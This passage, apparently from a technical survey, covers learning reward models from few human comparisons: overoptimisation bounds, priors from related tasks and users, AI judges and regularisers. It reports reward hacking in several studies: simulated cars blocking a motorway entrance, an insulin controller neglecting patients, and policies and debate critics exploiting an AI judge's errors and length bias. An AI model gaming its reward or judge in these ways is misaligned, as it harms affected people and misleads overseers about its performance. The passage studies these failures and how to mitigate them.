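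If $\varepsilon^2$ falls as $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which is the rate in Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, then the best $n$ grows as the cube root of $M$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten times as many comparisons, the best $n$ is only about twice as large, which adds 0.8 nats of divergence, and the guaranteed loss falls by roughly half.

No method of choosing answers can avoid the problem completely. Let $C$ be the average, over a good policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer is under that policy than under the starting policy. For any method and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value possible, Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which it loses at least

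$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 0.01 if $C = 16$, but 0.25 if $C = 10{,}000$. Best-of-n can do worse than the limit, while a method with a different penalty matches it up to a constant.

### A limit that depends on the number of comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit directly from $M$ and $K$. In its model, there are many possible answers, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random share $p$ of these answers is suitable, and the policy has to pick a suitable one. If $p = 0.1$, an answer that appears in the comparisons is useful for one prompt in ten.

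The developer chooses the $M$ pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The starting policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so its answers are worth $\mu$ on average. The gain $\Delta$ is how much better the optimised policy does, and it can never exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. The first uses a general inequality about how much an average can change between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

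$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big]$$

Let $P$ describe the optimised policy's choices and $Q$ the starting policy's, and let $f$ be $t$ times the chosen answer's reward above $\mu$, for any positive number $t$. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, the value for a bell curve. Dividing by $t$ gives

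$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, even if it is optimised using exact rewards.

The second part ignores $K$ and counts answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than the best suitable answer that people compared, or $\mu$ if that is higher. Call the amount by which this exceeds $\mu$ the excess, $Z$. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so

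$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Since $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$, taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same kind of bound as before, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Neither part depends on how the developer fits the reward model, and label noise following the Bradley-Terry model doesn't change the limit.

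### What 1,000 comparisons allow

The two terms in the minimum are equal when the divergence $K = \ln(1+2pM)$. Beyond that value, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. The table uses $p = 0.1$ only as an illustration, because Aouad and colleagues give no way to measure $p$ for a real task.

| Comparisons | KL divergence where the two limits meet | Best-of-n with about that divergence | Highest possible gain |
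|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 nats | $n = 56$ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 5.3 nats | $n = 545$ | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | 7.6 nats | $n = 5{,}400$ | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 9.9 nats | $n = 54{,}000$ | 4.5σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons allows 2.3 more nats of optimisation, but adds less to the possible gain than the previous one did. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight billion comparisons.

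The budget in the table is approximate. Aouad and colleagues recommend only that $K$ should grow like $\ln(pM)$. For 1,000 comparisons, $\ln(pM)$ is 4.6 nats rather than the table's 5.3, which would reduce $n$ from 545 to about 270. The conversion to $n$ uses the usual formula $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the sample. If a prompt has only two equally likely answers, such as yes and no, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

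The last column is also an upper bound, and the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee is far lower for small datasets. Their method compares every pair in a small group of answers to rank the whole group. With 1,000 comparisons, the group can have 44 answers, of which four or five suit a typical prompt. The best of these is on average only about 1σ above the mean, while the upper bound is 3.3σ. The guaranteed gain comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound only when both the dataset and the divergence are very large.

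The theory doesn't explain why true reward falls, either. In the construction that achieves the guaranteed gain, the proxy gives each answer its expected reward given the comparisons. The proxy is therefore right on average about whatever the policy picks, so a larger $K$ can never make the policy worse. The theory explains why optimisation stops helping, but the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves must come from reward models that are confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers.

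### Testing the formula on language models

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For every dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of $n$. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. For some of the experiments, the table shows how much of the variation in these peaks each formula explains. Each fit covers ten dataset sizes and has two free parameters.

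| Proxy and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion, exact | tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, so returns diminish sharply.

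The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fits about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the predicted form, $\sqrt{\ln M}$, fits significantly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves, scaled to start and end at the same points, differ by at most 4% of their total rise, so a small measurement error could make either fit better. They diverge more outside this range. With a thousand times more data, the further gain would be 85% of the gain already observed under $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and 111% under $\ln M$.

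The fit is good from 600 comparisons upwards, so a threshold at 2,000 like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments is unlikely here. Aouad and colleagues used much newer base models, which may need fewer labels to learn anything useful, but differences in the two studies' prompts and gold models may also explain the different results.

The experiment supports the shape of the formula more than the theoretical model behind it. The test used new prompts, with answers that nobody had compared. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about such answers, so the gain should have been zero. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, which the theory represents only loosely, through $p$. The gold scores didn't follow a bell curve either. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

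The number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so the benefit of more comparisons may come partly from more varied prompts. The researchers fitted the height of each peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so the fits don't test the recommended budget. They found the peak using the gold model, which a developer with only human labels doesn't have.

The labels came from a model rather than from people, and the program chose all the pairs before seeing any labels. The theory doesn't cover adaptive queries, which use earlier labels to pick the next pair and could do better. Both methods only chose among or reweighted responses from the starting policy, and neither trained a policy.

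### When the policy itself is trained

When training produces answers that the starting policy would almost never give, the number of comparisons predicts the result poorly. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges to pick the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. All learned from the same set of about 21,800 pairs, labelled by a gold model with 32 billion parameters. The judges then supplied the labels for training policies with online DPO.

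The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-model rating. When the judges and policies had four billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training.

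The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Because the study didn't vary the number of comparisons, it can't test a formula in $M$. However, reward models trained on the same comparisons can tolerate very different amounts of optimisation.

### Optimising without a limit

A very capable agent might find the best possible policy for its proxy, with no limit on divergence. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must then contain. If the agent should earn an average true reward of at least $v$, the number of bits must be at least

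$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right]$$

Here $v_0$ is slightly more than the agent would earn by optimising a reward unrelated to what people want. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable agent could bring about in the environment it happens to face, and $a$ is the highest of these chances. A small $a$ raises the requirement because most good outcomes may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

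If $v = 0.5$ and $v_0 = 0.01$, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the agent needs at least 2,300 comparisons if $a$ is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 million if $a$ is one in a million.

Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting the optimisation changes this. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to beat acting without any information, if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to its uninformed behaviour. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so a reward model fitted to a handful of comparisons might not be one.

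The large numbers depend on the assumption that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. If the agent knows in advance which outcomes share the same reward, $a$ becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group with the same reward. If $a$ is one half, the minimum in the example drops from 2,300 bits to fewer than five. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation would help this much in practice. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so reaching any member of a group may be barely easier than reaching one particular member.

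## Priors from pretraining, related tasks and existing rewards

The thousands of comparisons in Marklund and colleagues' example are necessary only if the agent starts knowing nothing about what people want. In practice, an engineer has a rough idea of the task, other robots have learned similar tasks, other users have answered similar questions, and a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing. Any of these sources can replace comparisons, but it can also mislead the agent, most easily where the comparisons provide no evidence.

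### A prior over reward weights

For a linear reward, Bayes' rule combines a prior $p(w)$ over the weights with the Bradley-Terry probability of each answer:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_i)$$

$D$ is the set of $n$ answers, and $\Delta_i$ is the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected clip in comparison $i$. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each list of weights given the answers.

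Suppose the delivery robot's reward has only two weights, $w_d$ for a delivery and $w_s$ for a scan, and the clips in every pair differ by equally many deliveries and scans. As before, such comparisons constrain only the sum of the weights. Enough comparisons will determine the sum, say as 2.5. But if the prior gives each weight an independent bell curve of the same width, the difference between the weights keeps exactly its prior distribution.

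The table shows the most probable weights under four such priors. The second column gives the weights after any large number of these comparisons. The third gives them after one more comparison, in which the person prefers a clip with one delivery and one scan to a clip with ten scans and no delivery.

| Prior for $(w_d, w_s)$ | After many matched comparisons | After one comparison that separates them |
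|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), standard deviation 1 | (2.25, 0.25) | (2.5, 0.0) |
| (0, 0), standard deviation 1 | (1.25, 1.25) | (2.4, 0.1) |
| (0, 2), standard deviation 1 | (0.25, 2.25) | (2.3, 0.2) |
| (0, 2), standard deviation 0.1 | (0.25, 2.25) | (0.3, 2.2) |

If the person wants deliveries, the first prior resolves the ambiguity correctly and the third resolves it wrongly. One comparison that separates the two features almost completely corrects the third prior. It hardly affects the fourth, because under such a confident prior the answer looks like a misclick. It would take about 20 such answers just to make the two weights equal. A developer who supplies a prior therefore has to judge where to centre it and how far to trust it.

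### Rewards learned on related tasks

The prior can also come from data. In Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, a reward network first learns from comparisons on old tasks, such as opening drawers and windows, and then adapts to a new one. The training uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that looks for network weights from which a little training goes a long way. If $D_i$ holds the comparisons for old task $i$, MAML updates the starting weights $\psi$ by

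$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_{i} L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

The expression inside the brackets is the network after one training step on task $i$, with step size $\alpha$. MAML therefore uses step size $\beta$ to minimise the loss after adaptation instead of the loss at the starting point. On the new task, the program restarts from $\psi$ whenever answers arrive and adapts using all the answers so far. This worked better than continuing from the previous reward network.

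Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten simulated manipulation tasks and tested on six others, using one-twentieth of the largest label budgets that PEBBLE had used. Success rates were near 100% on almost all the test tasks, about what PEBBLE achieved with the full budget, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the reduced budget. On three tasks, halving the labels again made little difference. The twentyfold reduction doesn't account for the comparisons used in pretraining, which a script generated from the known rewards of those tasks.

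The smaller budget made human labels practical. People taught the simulated robot to close a window, which they could not do with PEBBLE. They also found the robot's behaviour easier to compare, probably because the pretrained reward made the robot approach objects early on. But pairs that the program chose for disagreement often looked identical to people, so the researchers added a skip button and showed more pairs chosen at random. In reaching tests on a real arm, with policies trained in simulation on scripted labels, the arm ended about 6 cm from the goal on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

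The prior was a disadvantage when the task was closing a door. A robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, and PEBBLE made progress on the task from human labels. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, as the old tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as over-regularising the reward, and they expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the old ones.

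*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that adapts the policy without a separate reward-learning step. The agent learns across a family of tasks, then identifies a new task from a few comparisons chosen for information gain and designed to tolerate wrong answers. This method depends just as much on the new task resembling the family.

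### Rewards shared between users

When the reward should reflect one person's taste, the related tasks are other people. The usual approach gives every user a different mixture of the same $K$ base rewards:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

*LoRe* (2025) learns the base rewards $\phi_k$ from many users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps them fixed and learns only the weights $w_{u,k}$. Nobody has to name the base rewards, because users only rank pairs of answers and don't have to explain their criteria, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out.

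A typical language model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. Under Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, learning eight weights instead of 4,096 takes about 1/370 as many comparisons to reach the same error at 95% confidence. But this holds only if the new user's reward is a mixture of the shared ones. If none of the earlier users cared about reading level, for example, the mixture may have no weight for it, and more answers from the new user cannot add one.

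*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller but still large reduction in the answers needed from each user. Its method infers a user's weights on shared base rewards from 10 to 20 answers, up to 30 times fewer than standard reward learning needs. At each step, the user compares the pair of responses whose predicted score gap is most uncertain given the answers so far. With users simulated by language models, five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model. Real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of each user's own answers from that of the shared base rewards.

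Fitting the base rewards also creates degenerate solutions. Doubling every base reward and halving every user's weights leaves all predictions the same, and so does any other invertible mixing of the base rewards if the weights undo it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was sensitive to its starting point and sometimes produced uninformative user weights or very large values. They start training from a matrix factorisation of the observed answers and add a squared penalty on the user weights. The same penalty applies when a new user joins. It acts as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the model predicts no preferences for a user who has answered nothing.

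An average user is a more natural centre for the prior. *One Adapts to Any* uses MAML to learn starting weights for two base rewards, and gives users whom the model predicts badly more influence during training. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, it predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for one reward shared by everyone. Most of the other personalised methods did no better than the shared reward on this dataset. On Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons from each new user, the method predicted 69.6% of choices correctly, compared with 67.8% for the shared reward.

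For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, accuracy was about 38%, below the 50% of random guessing. Some of this is luck. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 43%. The prior may also mislead unusual people.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much a user's own answers add to prediction accuracy. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set the deviations to zero. In a sample of 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, learning a deviation from five answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points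 compared with using the shared part alone, because the deviation fitted noise. Personal deviations didn't help on PRISM either.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. With simulated users who often wanted opposite things, each user's own reward was 91% accurate, while a single shared reward was 52% accurate. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model encodes differently. Eldagla and colleagues also report, from correspondence with the developers of *LoRe*, that a bug in the released preprocessing affected *LoRe*'s published accuracies. In their corrected runs, *LoRe* fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but correctly predicted only 61% of new ones, slightly fewer than the general reward model it started from.

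The shared part did transfer. For people who had given no answers, it predicted choices about three points better than the general reward model did. The clearest benefit in these two datasets is therefore a good first guess about a new user, and a developer should check that a few personal labels improve on that guess before collecting them from everyone.

### Pretrained models as the starting point

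Reward models for text almost always start as pretrained language models, so a few comparisons only have to select among concepts the network already has, such as politeness or a correct proof, rather than teach them. Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit the base model's values.

Developers can go further and start from a reward model already trained on a huge number of comparisons, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from tens of millions of automatically curated pairs. In the experiments in *One Adapts to Any*, this model predicted 64.4% of the Reddit annotators' choices without any adaptation, compared with 62.6% for the previous Skywork version. A shared reward fitted to 2,000 comparisons from 20 of these annotators, using the older version's internal features, reached 67.8%. A small amount of data about the actual task therefore improved accuracy more than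 switching to the newer general model did, although this was only possible because the features came from earlier preference training.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses even fewer labels and leaves the model's weights alone. It relies on attention heads, the components through which a language model passes information between words:

1. Show the model labelled examples, each with a question about whether the answer meets a stated criterion.
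2. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average it over the examples.
3. Search by trial and error for the set of heads that best carries the criterion.
4. For a new answer, ask the same question, replace the outputs of those heads with the stored averages, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, scored 72.0% on the original RewardBench without examples, 76.1% with 12 examples per category and 77.2% with up to 130. Ordinary fine-tuning on 130 examples reached 73.6%. The gains were smaller or absent for broad criteria. On difficult chat questions, accuracy was 57.1% with 130 examples, compared with 58.6% when the model was just asked which answer was better.

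The same work introduced PreferenceHack, a test of whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one that is superficially attractive. Each of its six splits, three for text and three for images with text, has 80 examples for few-shot use and 920 for evaluation. GPT-4o-mini made the wrong answers longer, arranged them as structured lists or gave them a positive tone. The table shows accuracy on the text splits, where guessing would score 50%.

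| Model and method | Length | Format | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, asked to pick the better answer | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen, probability of "Yes" without examples | 17.7% | 50.7% | 93.6% |
| Qwen, Activation Reward Model | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Activation Reward Model | 49.2% | 79.9% | 90.1% |

With eighty examples, Qwen went from almost total failure on the length split to 78% accuracy, while LLaVA only reached chance. Qwen may have learned only to prefer shorter answers, which would be enough to pass because the wrong answers in this split are the lengthened ones. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models already penalise correct solutions for being long. A fairer test would include long correct answers and short wrong ones.

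PreferenceHack also tests only the ranking of prepared pairs. No policy optimised the scores, so the results don't show how well the method works when a policy searches for high-scoring answers. The method also requires a developer to know about a bias before collecting 80 examples of it.

### Correcting a reward that already exists

For many tasks, an engineer can write a reward that is roughly right. Cao and colleagues learn a correction to such a reward from comparisons. They limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1, instead of using the squared penalty described earlier, and rescale the rough reward to a standard deviation of 1. The correction network also receives the rough reward as an input, so it can learn where that reward is wrong.

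The experiments used three kinds of rough reward: distances written by hand, code written by GPT-5 from a description of the task, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. PEBBLE usually uses 5,000 questions for simulated manipulation. With only 500, its success rate fell below 60%, while the handwritten and GPT-5 rewards with corrections still reached 85% or more. In a test on two tasks, policies trained only on the rough rewards never exceeded 60% success, while those trained with corrections reached 100%.

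A good prior also protects against wrong labels. These are the success rates for pressing a button when a fixed share of the scripted labels was wrong:

| Method | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No rough reward | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten reward, corrected | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 reward, corrected | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Reward from demonstrations, corrected | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The reward from demonstrations was the weakest prior here. It was also the one that performed poorly when labels were few, because it gave poor guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. In a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, the method opened a window more reliably than PEBBLE. But the interface showed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", so these labels were not fully independent of the known reward.

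A rough reward can lead to harmful behaviour when a policy optimises it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) studied such rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one task, automated cars rewarded for average traffic speed learn to block a motorway entrance so that nobody can join. In another, an insulin controller whose reward emphasises the cost of treatment learns to neglect the patient's health.

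Their method again learns a correction $g$, but it chooses the comparisons differently. Each pair contains one trajectory from the policy that optimises the current reward and one from a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human examples. If the current policy exploits the reward, people see the exploit next to ordinary behaviour. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

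$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the corrected reward. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original reward ranks as the person does, and the first penalty discourages any correction to their rewards. $D^-$ contains the pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly, and the second penalty discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward.

Suppose an engineer's reward gives the delivery robot 1 per scan, and the person prefers a clip with one delivery and one scan to a clip with ten scans and no delivery. The original reward favours the wrong clip by 9. Training could fix this by adding more than 9 to the first clip or subtracting more than 9 from the second. Both fit the person's answer, but the second penalty makes the loss lower for subtraction. This builds in the assumption that the engineer's reward is too high for bad behaviour rather than too low for good behaviour.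 The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time, so enough labels can override that assumption.

On four tasks, this method matched or beat both learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction as Cao and colleagues do. After two rounds of comparisons, it did much better than every alternative on three tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the traffic task. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary one made performance lower and less stable. The method worked about as well even with a random reference policy.

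The evidence comes from three seeds and scripted labels for whole trajectories, which last up to 5,760 steps and would be very hard for a person to compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels based on regret, whereas the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward. In the insulin task, optimising the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse. The repair had removed the exploits that appeared in the comparisons, and longer optimisation apparently found others.

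### When cheap labels can replace expert ones

In fields such as medicine, education and law, cheap labels from non-specialists, software or an AI system may supplement a small number of expert labels. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* proves that adding cheap labels reduces the number of expert labels needed to learn the right policy if the cheap labels meet certain conditions.

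A simple case shows why conditions are necessary. As noted earlier, comparing two nearly equal answers $m$ times estimates their score gap with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose cheap raters and experts disagree about the gap by a typical amount $\tau$, equally often in either direction. Even an unlimited number of cheap labels then leaves an uncertainty of $\tau$ about the experts' view, which is what $4/\tau^2$ expert comparisons would leave. All the cheap labels together are therefore equivalent to 16 expert comparisons if $\tau = 0.5$, and 400 if $\tau = 0.1$.

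If the cheap raters all err in the same direction, such as by favouring long answers, the disagreement no longer averages out. Treating their labels as accurate creates a narrow prior in the wrong place, as in the last row of the first table. The obvious way to measure $\tau$ and detect a shared bias is to collect a modest number of expert labels on the same items before relying on the cheap ones.

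### AI judges and written rubrics

The cheapest labels come from a language model acting as a judge. A developer writes the scoring criteria, and the judge scores as many answers as training requires. More labels don't correct the judge's consistent errors, however, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors just as it exploits a learned reward.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this on competition-style mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check. They trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to convince a smaller, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its solutions were correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. Training never used the correct answers.

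The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Over the same period, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. A weaker judge failed sooner. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model wrote solutions and, in a separate turn, argued that a solution was wrong. If the solver received a reward of $r$, the critic received $1-r$, so the critic's reward rose when it pointed out errors that the judge would have missed. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and stayed near the peak for many more steps. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because without correct answers a developer cannot tell when to stop training.

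The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes cut short a useful explanation. The researchers think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

A written rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to check, makes the standard explicit and easy to correct. It can also serve as a prior. If five criteria cover everything that matters, the comparisons only have to determine their five weights. But clear criteria don't guarantee correct verdicts. The mathematics judge had one unambiguous criterion, whether the final answer was correct, and the policy still found wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In PreferenceHack, Qwen ranked only 18% of the length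 pairs correctly when asked whether an answer met a stated criterion. A rubric can also be incomplete. If it rewards accuracy and clarity but doesn't mention safety, the policy has no reason to avoid dangerous advice that is accurate and clear.

### The limits of a simplicity prior

All these priors contain specific knowledge about tasks or people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the more general approach of preferring the simplest explanation of what people do cannot work, however much behaviour a program observes.

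The problem is that behaviour depends on two unknowns, what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy $\pi$. An observer who knows the policy perfectly can only conclude that $p(R) = \pi$. For every reward there is some planner that makes this true, so the policy alone rules out no reward at all. Suppose a person always opens the drawer. The following explanations fit perfectly, along with the sensible one:

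| What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|
| nothing; every reward is zero | opens the drawer regardless of any reward |
| exactly what they do at each moment | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| to avoid exactly what they do at each moment | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A simplicity prior penalises the contrived explanations in the table only slightly, if at all. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Applying the planner to the reward in any correct pair produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of these explanations. The resulting programs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy.

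If a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, so do the reward multiplied by −1 and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for simpler programs cannot distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

These two results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short. It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In support, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an accurate account of human biases would need a great deal of detail, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of study have produced no simple method for separating wishes from mistakes. If the conjecture were false, the sensible explanation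 might be as simple as the degenerate ones, but a simplicity prior still wouldn't select it.

Learning from comparisons avoids this trap because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the planner in advance. If the true reward gap is 2, each typical answer has a probability of 88% under the correct reward and 12% under the opposite reward. After ten such answers, the correct reward is about 500 million times as likely as the opposite one. Cao and colleagues saw this in practice when they deliberately reversed the sign of an engineer's reward. The correction network learned from the comparisons to compensate, and the robot still reached 100% success.

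This reply works because it accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's main conclusion. They argue that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about people's wishes or rationality that observation cannot supply. The Bradley-Terry model is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because real mistakes are often systematic. For example, most readers miss the subtle errors that Xing describes. No number of labels can show whether people like an answer with such an error or have missed the error. Someone has to decide that the error counts against the answer, then check the facts or give the raters more time.

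## Regularisers on the reward model and on the policy

A developer without a rough reward, a related task or earlier users to draw on can still use regularisers to make training more cautious. These rely only on the assumption that extreme scores, unfamiliar answers and large changes in behaviour are more likely to be errors than improvements. Most tests of regularisers used tens of thousands of comparisons, so they provide only indirect evidence about training with a few hundred.

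### Penalties on weights and scores

The simplest regulariser adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, a multiple of the squared weights, to the loss. Each training step also shrinks every weight a little. No clip contains a scratch, so without the regulariser the delivery robot's scratch weight would stay at +0.3. With it, the weight moves towards zero. A weight of zero gives the robot no incentive either to scratch the walls or to avoid scratching them.

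Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of this penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Their method, which included this regulariser, worked with small datasets, and some of their robotics runs had only 350 labels. However, the held-out comparisons show the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons, so the adjustment can't detect a reward that fails on new behaviour.

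Their assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time changes the loss to

$$L = -\log\big(0.9\,\sigma(g) + 0.05\big)$$

where $g$ is the score gap in favour of the preferred clip. This limits the damage from a misclick. If other comparisons have put the rejected clip 5 points ahead, the gradient from one contrary label is 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 0.11 under this one. But the assumption doesn't keep scores finite, and it can even make a finite score infinite. If people prefer A to B in 96 of 100 comparisons, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 3.2. The modified model can't predict more than 95%, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

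A penalty can also act on the scores. For a preferred answer with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$,

$$r_w^2 + r_l^2 = \tfrac12(r_w - r_l)^2 + \tfrac12(r_w + r_l)^2$$

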